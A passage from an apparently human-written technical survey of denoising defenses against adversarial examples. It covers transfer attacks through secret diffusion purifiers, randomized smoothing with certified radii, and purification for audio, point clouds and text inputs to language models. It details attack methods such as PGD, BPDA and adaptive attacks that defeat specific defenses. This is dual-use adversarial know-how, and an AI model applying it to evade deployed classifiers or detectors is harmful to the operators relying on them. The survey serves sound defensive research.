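| JPEG, quality 20 | 10.6% | 19.4% | 35.8% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 7.4% | 63.6% |
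| MimicDiffusion | 7.6% | 24.8% | 44.4% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 58.0% |
| DC | 4.4% | 6.0% | 9.8% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 13.2% | 91.2% |

Wang and colleagues give an average success rate of 80.4% for the attack through the diffusion purifier, but this average includes the classifier without a denoiser. The average over the eight denoisers is 79.5%. The attack should succeed at the same rate against an operator who picks one of the eight at random for each image, so switching between them would offer little protection.

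The first column doesn't fit the paper's description of its test set, which should contain only images that every system classifies correctly without an attack. Random purifiers may label the same image differently on different runs, but a mean filter and JPEG always produce the same output, so their error rates in that column should be zero. Some of the "successful" attacks on these two are therefore probably ordinary mistakes. This hardly affects the main result, since the attack raised every denoiser's error rate by at least 53 points.

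DiffPure kept 36.4% accuracy under the transferred attack. In the *DiffBreak* tests, white-box attacks on ImageNet at the same budget left it with 30% to 33% accuracy under majority vote. The classifiers and test rules differ, but hiding the purifier seems to have given the operator little extra protection here.

Secrecy protected DC much better on the shop pages, probably because the attacker had optimized perturbations to survive JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur, but not a diffusion model. In Wang and colleagues' test, perturbations built through a mean filter likewise beat DC only 9.8% of the time. How much secrecy protects a diffusion purifier therefore depends on whether attackers use their own diffusion model, and suitable ones are public.

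The attacker's purifier doesn't have to match the secret one closely. The attack beat DiffPure 63.6% of the time with three denoising steps and 57.6% with one. Success fell further, to 49.0%, when the attacker used one random run per attack step instead of averaging over several. It was 15.8% when the attacker treated the purifier as the identity function in the backward pass. The more elaborate attacks from DiffHammer and DiffBreak did worse on average than plain PGD through the same purifier, although DiffBreak's attack limited how different the image looked instead of the change to each pixel.

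At a budget of 8/255, the transferred attack succeeded against DiffPure 97.8% of the time. Large perturbations can cause mistakes just by damaging the image, but random damage would rarely produce a chosen label, so the team also ran a targeted version at 16/255. It succeeded against DiffPure 66.0% of the time, compared with 0% for targeted PGD on the classifier alone.

Not every substitute model works, however. Räber and colleagues ran a limited attack on a diffusion purifier using gradients from a U-Net trained to imitate it. They suspected that the U-Net had not captured how much the purifier's output varies between runs.

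### Why transfer works better in one direction

The four-pixel example shows the same asymmetry. The perturbation computed on the classifier alone has no effect when the denoiser is used, while the one computed through the denoiser lowers the score by 2ε whether or not the denoiser is used. Diffusion models tend to keep a slight darkening of a whole region, which also passes through a mean filter and JPEG. But a perturbation computed through a mean filter may rely on patterns that the filter keeps and a diffusion model removes.

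Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of this in sensitivity maps, which show where a denoiser's output still responds to small changes in its input. They add 16/255 to some values of an image and subtract it from the others at random, clean the result, and compare it with the cleaned original. They repeat this with five noise patterns, averaging ten runs each time for random denoisers. Each output value then gets one of three labels:

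- **Purified:** the value never moves by more than 2/255.
- **Smooth:** it moves by more than 2/255 every time and always in the same direction, although the noise at that position sometimes went up and sometimes down.
- **Sensitive:** it behaves in any other way.

For example, an output value counts as smooth if it moves by +5, +4, +6, +3 and +5 levels while the noise at that position has both signs. It counts as sensitive if it moves by +5, −4, +6, −3 and +1, and an attacker may be able to use it.

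The maps contained many smooth values and fewer purified ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that denoisers mostly push perturbations in a constant direction and seldom restore the original output. The maps were positively correlated for every pair of denoisers, and stronger purifiers left fewer sensitive values. They therefore recommend building attacks through a purifier with few sensitive values, since other denoisers are likely to leave those values sensitive too.

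For random purifiers, part of the smoothing may come from the measurement. All five comparisons use the same cleaned original, which is an average of only ten runs. If the added noise had no effect on a purifier's output, this baseline and the five averages compared with it would differ only by chance. The baseline would then be the lowest or highest of the six a third of the time, giving all five differences the same sign. Whenever they also exceeded 2/255, the value would wrongly count as smooth.

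The similarity between maps is also hard to interpret without comparing it to chance. Two unrelated maps that each mark 80% of values as sensitive and the rest as purified would have a similarity of 0.8 on a scale where identical maps score 1. By the paper's rule, a 5 × 5 mean filter should leave about 94% of values sensitive. The transfer rates are better evidence of shared weaknesses because they don't depend on these labels.

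### When the classifier is secret too

In Wang and colleagues' test, the attacker had the exact classifier, and only the denoiser was secret. The team kept the classifier fixed to isolate the effect of the denoisers, but an operator may well hide both the classifier and the denoiser. Perturbations transfer poorly between ordinary classifiers at this budget. Without any denoiser, PGD examples built on the ResNet-50 fooled three other classifiers only 2.8% of the time on average, and the best of six specialized transfer attacks reached 14.3%.

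Lei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner*, tested attacks on classifiers unknown to the attacker behind a diffusion purifier, allowing much larger perturbations of up to 16/255. An attack computed through the purifier and a ResNet-50 succeeded 93.4% of the time against that same system, and 31% to 39% of the time against four other classifiers behind the same purifier.

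Their own attack, ScorePGD, uses neither the secret purifier nor the secret classifier. At each step, it adds noise to the image and lowers the probability that a public classifier, trained on noisy images, assigns to the correct label. It fooled each of the five protected classifiers 62% to 75% of the time. Ordinary PGD with the same perturbation budget fooled the four unknown ones only 12% to 23% of the time, so the size of the perturbation alone doesn't explain the result. A classifier trained on noisy images probably relies on features that survive noise, which a purifier also has to keep. With a budget of 8/255, ScorePGD's success rate fell to 39.0% for the protected ResNet-50 and 37.8% for a ResNet-101.

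Perturbations that aren't designed to survive a purifier can transfer poorly. One example comes from tools that protect photographs from AI editing by adding a perturbation, typically computed on one model, to disrupt editing models. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six of these tools on 2,100 editing tasks. Rebuilding a protected image with a differently designed model largely erased the perturbation, and people could then edit the image freely.

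An attacker who can query a system can also copy the denoiser and classifier together. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested this attack on nine defenses, including BaRT's random transformations, a JPEG variant and ComDefend, a learned codec that adds noise to the compressed image. The researchers submitted training images to each defense, recorded the labels, trained a new network on the images and labels, and attacked that network. Seven of the nine defenses raised accuracy under black-box attacks by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended classifier on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures.

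Labeling the full CIFAR-10 training set takes 50,000 queries. A strict query limit would prevent this, but the team also tested attackers with as little as 1% of the data. A detector that looks for suspicious sequences of queries might miss the attack, because the attacker submits ordinary images instead of many slightly altered copies of one.

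## Denoisers with provable guarantees

Accuracy measured under one attack is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack, and stronger attacks kept lowering the figure for DiffPure. A certified defense comes with a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the label. Randomized smoothing, the main certified defense for large image classifiers, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so many recent versions denoise each copy before classifying it.

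### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that later work uses. It starts from any classifier f and defines a smoothed classifier F:

F(x) = the label c that maximizes P(f(x + η) = c), where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

Suppose f gives the same label to at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half. Then F gives that label to every image within an ℓ2 distance of

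R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ is again the standard normal distribution function, and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of the distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale and p = 0.9, the certified radius R is 0.64.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that is consistent with p. A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖ without changing its shape. The share of correct labels falls most if everything f gets wrong lies in the direction of the move. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to δ, Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the center of the cloud. The move uses up ‖δ‖/σ of that distance, so the correct share is still at least

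Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a perturbation of size 0.5 leaves at least 61% of the copies with the right label. At 0.64 the bound falls to 50%, so another label could win the vote.

The formula is exact for a linear classifier because the boundary is flat. Without the averaging step, the four-pixel classifier's boundary is 0.47 from the input. With σ = 0.5, the classifier labels 83% of noisy copies correctly, and the formula also gives 0.47. Smoothing leaves every label unchanged, so it doesn't make this classifier more robust.

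The guarantee covers every perturbation within R, whether the attacker finds it with exact gradients, with BPDA or by chance. It holds for any f, including one that rounds its input, makes random choices or contains a diffusion model. The operator estimates p by counting labels on noisy copies, without running an attack, so gradient masking can't inflate the result.

### How much a radius covers

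Within an ℓ2 radius of 0.64, an attacker could change a single color value by 163 levels out of 255, or a thousand values by 5 levels each. But the usual ImageNet budget allows a change of 4/255 to every value of a 224 × 224 color image, which has an ℓ2 size of √150,528 × 4/255, or about 6.1, almost ten times the radius. Spread evenly over the image, 0.64 allows a change of only 0.4 levels per value, less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. The certificate therefore does not cover most of the perturbations allowed by the usual budget.

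More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides the object and lowers p. The number of noisy copies also limits the radius, because nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it, using 100 copies to guess the most common label and up to 100,000 more to count how often it occurs. From that count they compute a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. If the bound isn't above one half, the system abstains.

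If 90 of 100 copies agree, the lower bound is about 0.78, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.38. If 9,000 of 10,000 agree, the bound is 0.89 and the radius 0.61. Even when every copy gets the same label, the bound stays below 1, which caps the radius:

| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius | At σ = 0.25 | At σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 3.20 |
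| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 3.81 |

To certify a radius of 3 with σ = 1 and 10,000 copies, at most three copies may get a different label.

Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. Predicting a label without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system then abstained on 12% of ordinary images, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can also make the system abstain often, because a perturbation just inside the certified radius may bring the vote close to a tie.

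### Why a denoiser comes first

Noise with σ = 0.25 has a standard deviation of about 64 on the 0–255 pixel scale. A classifier trained only on clean photographs mislabels most images at this noise level, which makes p too low to certify anything. Cohen and colleagues solved this by training the classifier on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a trained denoiser D in front of it, so that each vote is f(D(x + η)). The proof still holds because D and f together form one classifier.

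This denoiser has an easier task than the ones in earlier sections. It has to remove Gaussian noise that the operator added at a known strength and that the attacker can't choose. It doesn't have to remove the attacker's perturbation.

Salman and colleagues trained denoisers with two losses. One is the squared pixel difference between the denoised copy D(x + η) and the clean image x. The other, the stability loss, penalizes the denoiser when the classifier's output on the denoised copy differs from its label for the clean image. The stability loss worked better than the pixel loss, as a similar loss had for Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser. Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser on substitute classifiers when they had no access to a classifier's gradients. They used this version to protect four commercial image-recognition services, including Google's and Amazon's.

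Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a system labels correctly and certifies to at least the stated radius. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 4% without a denoiser, 31% with a denoiser trained on substitute classifiers, and 33% with one trained on the ResNet-50 itself. A classifier trained on noisy images reached 52%, so the denoisers of 2020 closed only part of the gap.

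### One denoising step

Diffusion models are much better at removing Gaussian noise. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier and trained neither. The only adjustment is to find the time t at which the diffusion model expects the right amount of noise:

σ² = (1 − α(t)) / α(t)

Here σ is on the diffusion model's scale from −1 to 1, so it is twice its value on the 0-to-1 scale. A σ of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale requires α = 0.8, which corresponds to t = 0.145 in DiffPure's schedule. DiffPure uses almost the same value, 0.15, on ImageNet.

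The system multiplies the noisy copy by √α(t), runs the network once and classifies its estimate of the clean image. This single estimate is blurry, but classifiers labeled it more accurately than the sharp result of the full reverse process. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the fresh noise added in each reverse step, which destroys information about the image and leads the model to generate false details, sometimes those of another class. Their test with a sampler that adds no fresh noise supports this explanation. At σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, 18 steps with that sampler raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%.

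Training the denoiser on many noise levels also helped. At σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly labeled 60.1% of CIFAR-10 images when the denoiser was trained only on that level, and 72.3% when it was a standard diffusion model, trained on many.

On ImageNet, with 10,000 noisy copies per image, certified accuracy was 71.1% at a radius of 0.5, more than twice what Salman and colleagues achieved. Part of the gain came from a stronger classifier, which was trained on additional data and scored 88.6% on clean images.

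### Voting within each noisy copy

*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) returns to the full reverse process but runs it many times. It denoises each noisy copy 40 times with fresh randomness, using ten steps each time, and takes the most common of the 40 labels as that copy's vote. The false details the denoiser adds differ from run to run, so they tend to cancel out. Taking more denoising steps raised certified accuracy with this inner vote but lowered it without the vote.

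DensePure reached 67.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0, compared with 59.8% for one-step denoising on the same 500 ImageNet images with the same diffusion model and classifier. With 10,000 noisy copies, DensePure needs four million network evaluations per image, 400 times as many as one-step denoising.

The inner vote makes a likely label more likely and an unlikely one less likely. With two possible labels and five runs, the majority vote is correct 84% of the time if each run is correct 70% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each run is correct 40% of the time. This fits a result in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), where going from one run to five raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

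### Why a single purification has no guarantee

DiffPure on ImageNet adds about as much noise as smoothing with σ = 0.26, then denoises and classifies the image in much the same way. But it returns the label of one noisy copy, while the theorem applies to the most common label across all noisy copies. For a single run, the proof only limits how often the label is wrong. In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the chance of a correct label may fall to 61% at a distance of 0.5. At that rate, an attacker who resubmits the image will soon get an error. An operator who purifies each image only once never measures p, and so has no radius to report.

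Taking a vote would give DiffPure a certificate with a small radius. At σ = 0.26, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies certifies a radius of only 0.83. The smooth perturbations that defeated a majority vote in the *DiffBreak* tests can easily exceed that radius, so they don't contradict the theorem. For example, darkening a block of 16 × 16 pixels by 20 levels is a change with an ℓ2 size of 2.2.

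Most other denoisers don't meet the theorem's conditions. JPEG compression and median filters add no noise. Guided purifiers such as GDMP add noise, but the guidance makes their output depend on more than the noisy copy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* certifies a guided purifier by adding noise to the guidance as well.

### Diffusion models as certified classifiers

The systems above still depend on a separate classifier, which can mislabel an imperfectly denoised image. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, did without one. They used a diffusion model h that takes a class label y as an additional input. To classify an image, the system adds noise, denoises the result once for every class, and picks the class that gives the smallest error:

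score(y) = −Σₜ wₜ · E‖h(xₜ, t, y) − x‖²

where xₜ is the image with the noise of time t and wₜ is a weight. Each score is an average over Gaussian noise, so it can't change abruptly when x changes slightly. Chen and colleagues proved a limit on how fast it changes, which gives a certificate without any vote. However, the radius can never exceed 0.39 and averaged only 0.156.

To certify larger radii, they adapted the method to noisy images and applied randomized smoothing. The clean image isn't available then, so the system compares each result with a one-step denoised estimate. With 10,000 noisy copies, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.7% at a radius of 0.5. TARO kept 69.2% accuracy under an actual attack with the same budget, but the certified figure holds against any attack within that radius.

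Ten thousand copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten classes require 100 million network evaluations per image, though the paper's own figure is a billion. The computation also grows with the number of classes. For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels, used only 1,000 copies and ruled out unlikely classes early. Certified accuracy was 38.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 32.8% at 1.0.

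### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, kept one-step denoising but fine-tuned the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes. For each training image, they drew random noise, changed it in the direction that raises the classifier's loss after denoising, and trained on the resulting image. The method resembles adversarial training, except that the attack changes the noise instead of the image.

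The tables compare certified accuracy at different ℓ2 radii, first on full-size ImageNet images and then on CIFAR-10.

| ImageNet | Noisy copies | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 10,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 10,000 | 77.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
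| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

| CIFAR-10 | Noisy copies | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 100,000 | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned | 100,000 | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 100,000 | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | 10,000 | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
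| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 10,000 | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues describe their results as the best to date, but their ImageNet comparison covers only one-step methods. DensePure, from 2022, still does better at three of the five radii, though it uses a larger classifier and far more computation. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their results there have a standard error of about five percentage points. Their gain on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.0 is clearer.

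Each figure in these tables uses the noise level that works best at that radius, so no single system achieves a whole row. With σ = 0.25, Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 and none at 1.0. With σ = 1, they certified 13.1% at a radius of 3, but only 50.0% at 0.5.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) avoids this choice by picking σ separately for each image. Because an attacker might perturb the image to change σ, a first smoothed model chooses σ and certifies a radius within which that choice can't change. A second smoothed model classifies the image with the chosen noise and certifies its own radius. The smaller of the two radii applies to the whole system. In relative terms, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 15.6% higher at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0% higher at 0.75 than with earlier methods that vary the noise. On ImageNet, it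 was 17.1% higher at 1.0. The first model adds about 60% to the computation.

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) extends smoothing from labels to a network's internal representations of an image. It trains a small denoiser to keep the representation of a denoised copy close to that of the clean image.

A competing approach certifies the network itself, without noise or a denoiser, by limiting how fast its output can change as its input changes. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales this approach to models with billions of parameters and raises two objections to randomized smoothing. The first is that each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. This risk can be reduced to one in a million with little loss, since the largest radius that 10,000 noisy copies can certify falls only from 3.2σ to 3.0σ. The second objection is harder to answer, because each certificate takes thousands of passes through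 the network, and a diffusion denoiser makes every pass slower.

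## Denoising sound, text, point clouds and tables

Photographs suit denoisers well because images of a given size share the same grid of pixels, neighboring pixels tend to have similar values, and small changes to those values are hard to see. Sound recordings, however, vary in length, 3D scans are unordered sets of points, and there are no intermediate values between two words. A denoiser for each of these data types needs its own definition of a neighbor and a small change. Denoising also assumes that adversarial perturbations lie in irrelevant detail and push inputs away from natural data, and both assumptions may fail in new ways for these data types.

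### Rounding and downsampling sound

A digital recording is a sequence of samples, often 16,000 per second, each a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) tried simple defenses from image classification on such recordings. They rounded each sample to the nearest multiple of 256, replaced it with the median of its neighbors, or halved the sampling rate and then reconstructed the missing samples.

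These methods worked well against an attack that did not take them into account, tested on one-second commands such as "yes" and "stop". The attack changed each sample by at most 5 and produced the attacker's chosen word 84% of the time. Rounding cut this to 2.1%, the median filter to 2.7% and downsampling to 3.2%. Rounding lowered accuracy on clean recordings only from 89.2% to 89.0%. But it restored the correct label for 63.8% of the altered recordings, so about a third apparently got a different wrong label.

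Yang and colleagues then attacked a system that transcribes whole sentences, this time taking the rounding into account. They allowed only perturbations that are whole multiples of the rounding step q, because rounding passes these on unchanged:

round((x + qδ) / q) = round(x / q) + δ

The attack produced the chosen sentence for 98% of recordings from one dataset and 100% from another. Similar attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time against the median filter and at least 90% against downsampling.

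But on the Common Voice dataset, the peak amplitude of the perturbations rose about 20-fold, from 36 decibels below the peak of the speech to 9.5 below. The restriction to whole multiples of q probably accounts for most of that increase, since a sample close to a rounding boundary needs only a small change to round differently. *WaveGuard* (2021) instead used BPDA to defeat a coarser rounding, with levels about 1,024 apart, and its perturbations were 37 decibels below the speech.

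### Processing based on speech

*WaveGuard* is a detector that works like feature squeezing. It transcribes a recording before and after processing and rejects it if the two texts differ too much. Two of its processing methods are specific to sound. Mel inversion keeps only the energy in a set of frequency bands, spaced roughly as human hearing distinguishes pitch, and rebuilds the waveform from those. Linear predictive coding (LPC) predicts each sample from the p samples before it:

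x(n) = Σₖ aₖ · x(n − k) + e(n)

The coefficients aₖ describe the shape of the speaker's vocal tract. LPC keeps them and replaces the remainder e(n) with random noise.

The table gives the detector's AUC for separating adversarial recordings from clean ones (0.5 is random guessing). The adaptive attacks had to make the system produce the same chosen sentence with and without the processing. The column headings give the largest change allowed to any sample.

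| Processing | Unaware attack | Adaptive, 500 | Adaptive, 1,000 | Adaptive, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 6 bits | 0.99 | 0.11 | – | – |
| Downsampling | 1.00 | 0.31 | – | – |
| Filtering out high and low frequencies | 1.00 | 0.45 | – | – |
| Mel inversion | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| LPC | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

The attack needed an average peak change of more than 2,000 to defeat Mel inversion or LPC. That change is clearly audible and over 25 times as large as the one needed without a defense. One reason may be that the attacker has to control a whole sequence of words, not a single label. The result is less certain for Mel inversion than for LPC, because the attack on Mel inversion differentiated through an iterative procedure that reconstructs the waveform, and gradients through long loops have often been misleading in attacks on images.

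Yang and colleagues proposed detecting adversarial audio by transcribing the first half of a recording separately and comparing the result with the first half of the full transcript. One recording altered to produce "this is an adversarial example" gave "thes on adequate" when only its first half was transcribed. The detector's AUC was 0.94 on Common Voice but fell to 0.61 when the attacker knew where the cut would be. Choosing the cut at random raised it to 0.89 against the same attack. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) later presented an attack that evaded this kind of check with every recording, at each of three cut points. The attack used several other speech recognizers to build its perturbations, and median smoothing barely affected the perturbations either.

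### Diffusion purification of sound

*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces AudioPure, which applies DiffPure's procedure of adding noise and then removing it to the waveform. AudioPure uses DiffWave, a diffusion model for sound, and only 3 of the model's 200 noise steps. DiffPure's equations left audible noise in the output, so Wu and colleagues changed the denoising process to match the noise levels DiffWave had been trained with.

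The AudioPure experiments used recordings of spoken digits, with samples scaled to between −1 and 1. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.002 and the ℓ2 budget was 0.253. The white-box attacks used 100 steps of PGD. The last column shows accuracy under an attack that only queries the system.

| Defense | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Median smoothing | 100% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
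| Downsampling | 99% | 1% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| AudioPure | 97% | 84% | 84% | 86% |
| Diffusion on the spectrogram | 99% | 71% | 49% | – |

The last row comes from a version that treats sound as an image. It purifies the spectrogram, which shows how much energy each frequency carries over time, and it did much worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that the spectrogram holds less information than the waveform.

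As with images, larger perturbations require more noise. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.016, eight times the usual one, accuracy under a ten-step attack was 53% with three noise steps and 69% with five. At the usual budget, ten noise steps lowered accuracy to 67% because they also removed some of the speech.

AudioPure's lead over adversarial training needs checking with better gradients. Wu and colleagues computed theirs with the adjoint method, which had made DiffPure look much more robust than it was. AudioPure has only three denoising steps, so an attacker could easily differentiate through them directly. More random draws and more PGD steps hardly changed the result, but neither would correct a wrong gradient.

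Randomized smoothing gives a more dependable figure. With 100,000 noisy copies and one-step denoising, AudioPure gave 40% of recordings a certified ℓ2 radius of at least 0.25. A one-second recording has 16,000 samples, and changing each by 0.002 gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.253, so this radius is almost as large as the largest change allowed in the attacks. On ImageNet, a typical certified radius is only about a tenth of the corresponding distance. A classifier trained on noisy recordings did almost as well as AudioPure at a radius of 0.25 (39%), but worse at 1.0 (14%, compared with 21% for AudioPure).

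### When the fine detail is the evidence

Purification is riskier for detectors of synthetic speech, because they rely on faint traces of the synthesis that a denoiser may remove along with the perturbation. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* measured this by purifying every recording more strongly than was optimal for one detector, AASIST. The equal error rate rose from 1.9% to 6.3% on unattacked recordings and from 20.8% to 24.4% on attacked ones. This is the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech.

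The proposed defense, DGAP, therefore purifies only suspicious recordings:

1. Purify the recording lightly and measure how far the detector's "genuine" score falls.
2. If the fall is no larger than is usual for unattacked recordings, classify the original recording.
3. Otherwise, purify the original strongly and classify the result.

With this check, the strong purification gave error rates of 2.3% without an attack and 9.3% with one.

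On a separate test set, DGAP's advantage over simpler methods mostly disappeared once the attack took the defense into account. The table shows equal error rates for AASIST under PGD.

| Defense | No attack | Unaware attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 61.9% | 64.2% |
| Rounding | 4.1% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| LPC | 2.8% | 48.9% | 56.7% |
| DiffPure | 4.1% | 9.2% | 26.7% |
| DGAP | 1.8% | 4.3% | 25.0% |

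LPC, one of the two best methods for protecting transcription, was nearly useless here. The adaptive attack kept the change in score just below DGAP's threshold, so DGAP flagged 33% of attacked recordings, down from 93%.

DGAP had the lowest error rate under the adaptive attack on a second detector, but it was only 0.8 points below DiffPure's. The adaptive test used 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings, so one recording could account for that difference. The attack was also weak, with 20 steps, eight random draws per step and the identity function in place of the purifier's gradient. Even the light purification took 6 to 9 seconds per recording on a graphics card, which would be too slow for most live calls.

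### Removing outliers from point clouds

Laser scanners and depth cameras record objects as point clouds, which are unordered lists of 3D positions. An attacker can move, add or delete points. Most tests use ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories, with 1,024 points sampled from each object's surface.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *DUP-Net*, remove points that lie unusually far from their neighbors. For each point i, the defense computes dᵢ, the average distance to its k nearest neighbors, and keeps the point only if

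dᵢ < d̄ + α · σ

where d̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances over the whole cloud. Suppose d̄ is 0.05, σ is 0.01 and α is 1.1, so the threshold is 0.061. If an attacker pulls a point 0.05 straight off a flat surface, its distance to neighbors that were 0.05 away becomes 0.071, and the defense removes it. If the attacker pulls it only 0.01, the distance becomes 0.051 and the point stays. A trained network then fills in the surface with additional points.

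Zhou and colleagues justify this with the natural-data assumption. Against attacks designed without knowledge of it, the defense undid 83.8% of those that moved points and 50% of those that added points, but only 9% of those that deleted 200 points. Deletion leaves no outliers to remove, so the network has to estimate the missing shape from the remaining points. IF-Defense, described in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023), also starts by removing outliers, but then uses a network that estimates the object's surface and spreads the points evenly over it.

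Once DUP-Net has decided which points to keep, the gradient can pass through those points as usual, although Zhou and colleagues regarded the non-differentiable removal step as an advantage. Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, used this gradient to reduce DUP-Net's accuracy from 84.5% under an unaware attack to 0%, while the average ℓ2 change rose from 0.77 to 1.62. When PGD could change each coordinate by at most 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1, accuracy was 5.4% with DUP-Net and 7.1% without it. As in the example above, such small shifts create few outliers.

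### Diffusion and filtering for point clouds

*PointDP* (Sun, Nie and colleagues, 2022) purifies point clouds with a diffusion model, using 10 of its 200 noise steps. Point clouds have no color or texture to guide the reconstruction, so the model also receives a numerical summary of the input cloud. Accuracy under attack averaged more than 75% across six classifiers, but the attacks were computed on the classifiers alone, without the purification step. Clean accuracy fell by 4.9 points on average.

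The summary gives an attacker who knows about the defense a second target, much as guidance does in image purifiers such as GDMP. Sun and Nie's team designed one adaptive attack that pushes the summary away from its clean value and another that uses the adjoint method to compute gradients through the denoising. The second attack may therefore share AudioPure's problem. They also found that adversarial training is a weaker defense for point clouds than for images. Black-box attacks reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained models to about 10%, which suggests that the models' earlier robustness came partly from gradient masking.

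The fine-detail assumption has its own version for 3D shapes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PWAVEP*, connect each point to its 20 nearest neighbors and measure how unevenly a perturbation h moves connected points:

Σ (hᵢ − hⱼ)², summed over connected pairs

Li and Liu's team argues that attackers who want to stay unnoticed prefer to displace the points in a cloud unevenly, because moving a whole region together changes the shape more by a common measure of distance between clouds. Summing the squared differences between neighboring points' displacements measures this unevenness. Along a chain of three points, displacements of +1, −1, +1 give 8, while +1, +1, +1 give 0. The team's defense deletes the most suspicious points and smooths a larger group of moderately suspicious ones. At best, it raised accuracy on attacked objects from near 0% to 97%, while losing about one percentage point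 on clean objects.

The argument depends on the attacker trying to minimize that distance. An attacker limited only in how far each point may move has no reason to avoid smooth displacements, which this filter would largely preserve. On images, it was smooth changes that defeated DiffPure. The paper's threat model assumes the attacker has access to the classifier and the dataset, but doesn't specify whether the attacker knows about the defense.

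### Text and pictures given to language models

Words have no small changes. Replacing "good" with "bad" alters one word, and so does replacing it with "fine", so counting changed words says little about whether the meaning survived. Rounding and averaging don't apply, so defenses for text use other methods:

- **Masking and refilling** hides some words and has a language model guess them from the context. This can remove an odd synonym or a deliberate misspelling. But in "the acting was ___", the model may well fill in the opposite of what the reviewer wrote.
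- **Paraphrasing** has a language model restate the whole text, which tends to drop meaningless strings of characters that an attacker has added.
- **Retokenization** leaves the text alone and changes how the system splits it into tokens, the pieces of words that a language model reads. "Terrible" might become "ter" and "rible". This can disrupt an attack that depends on an exact sequence of tokens.

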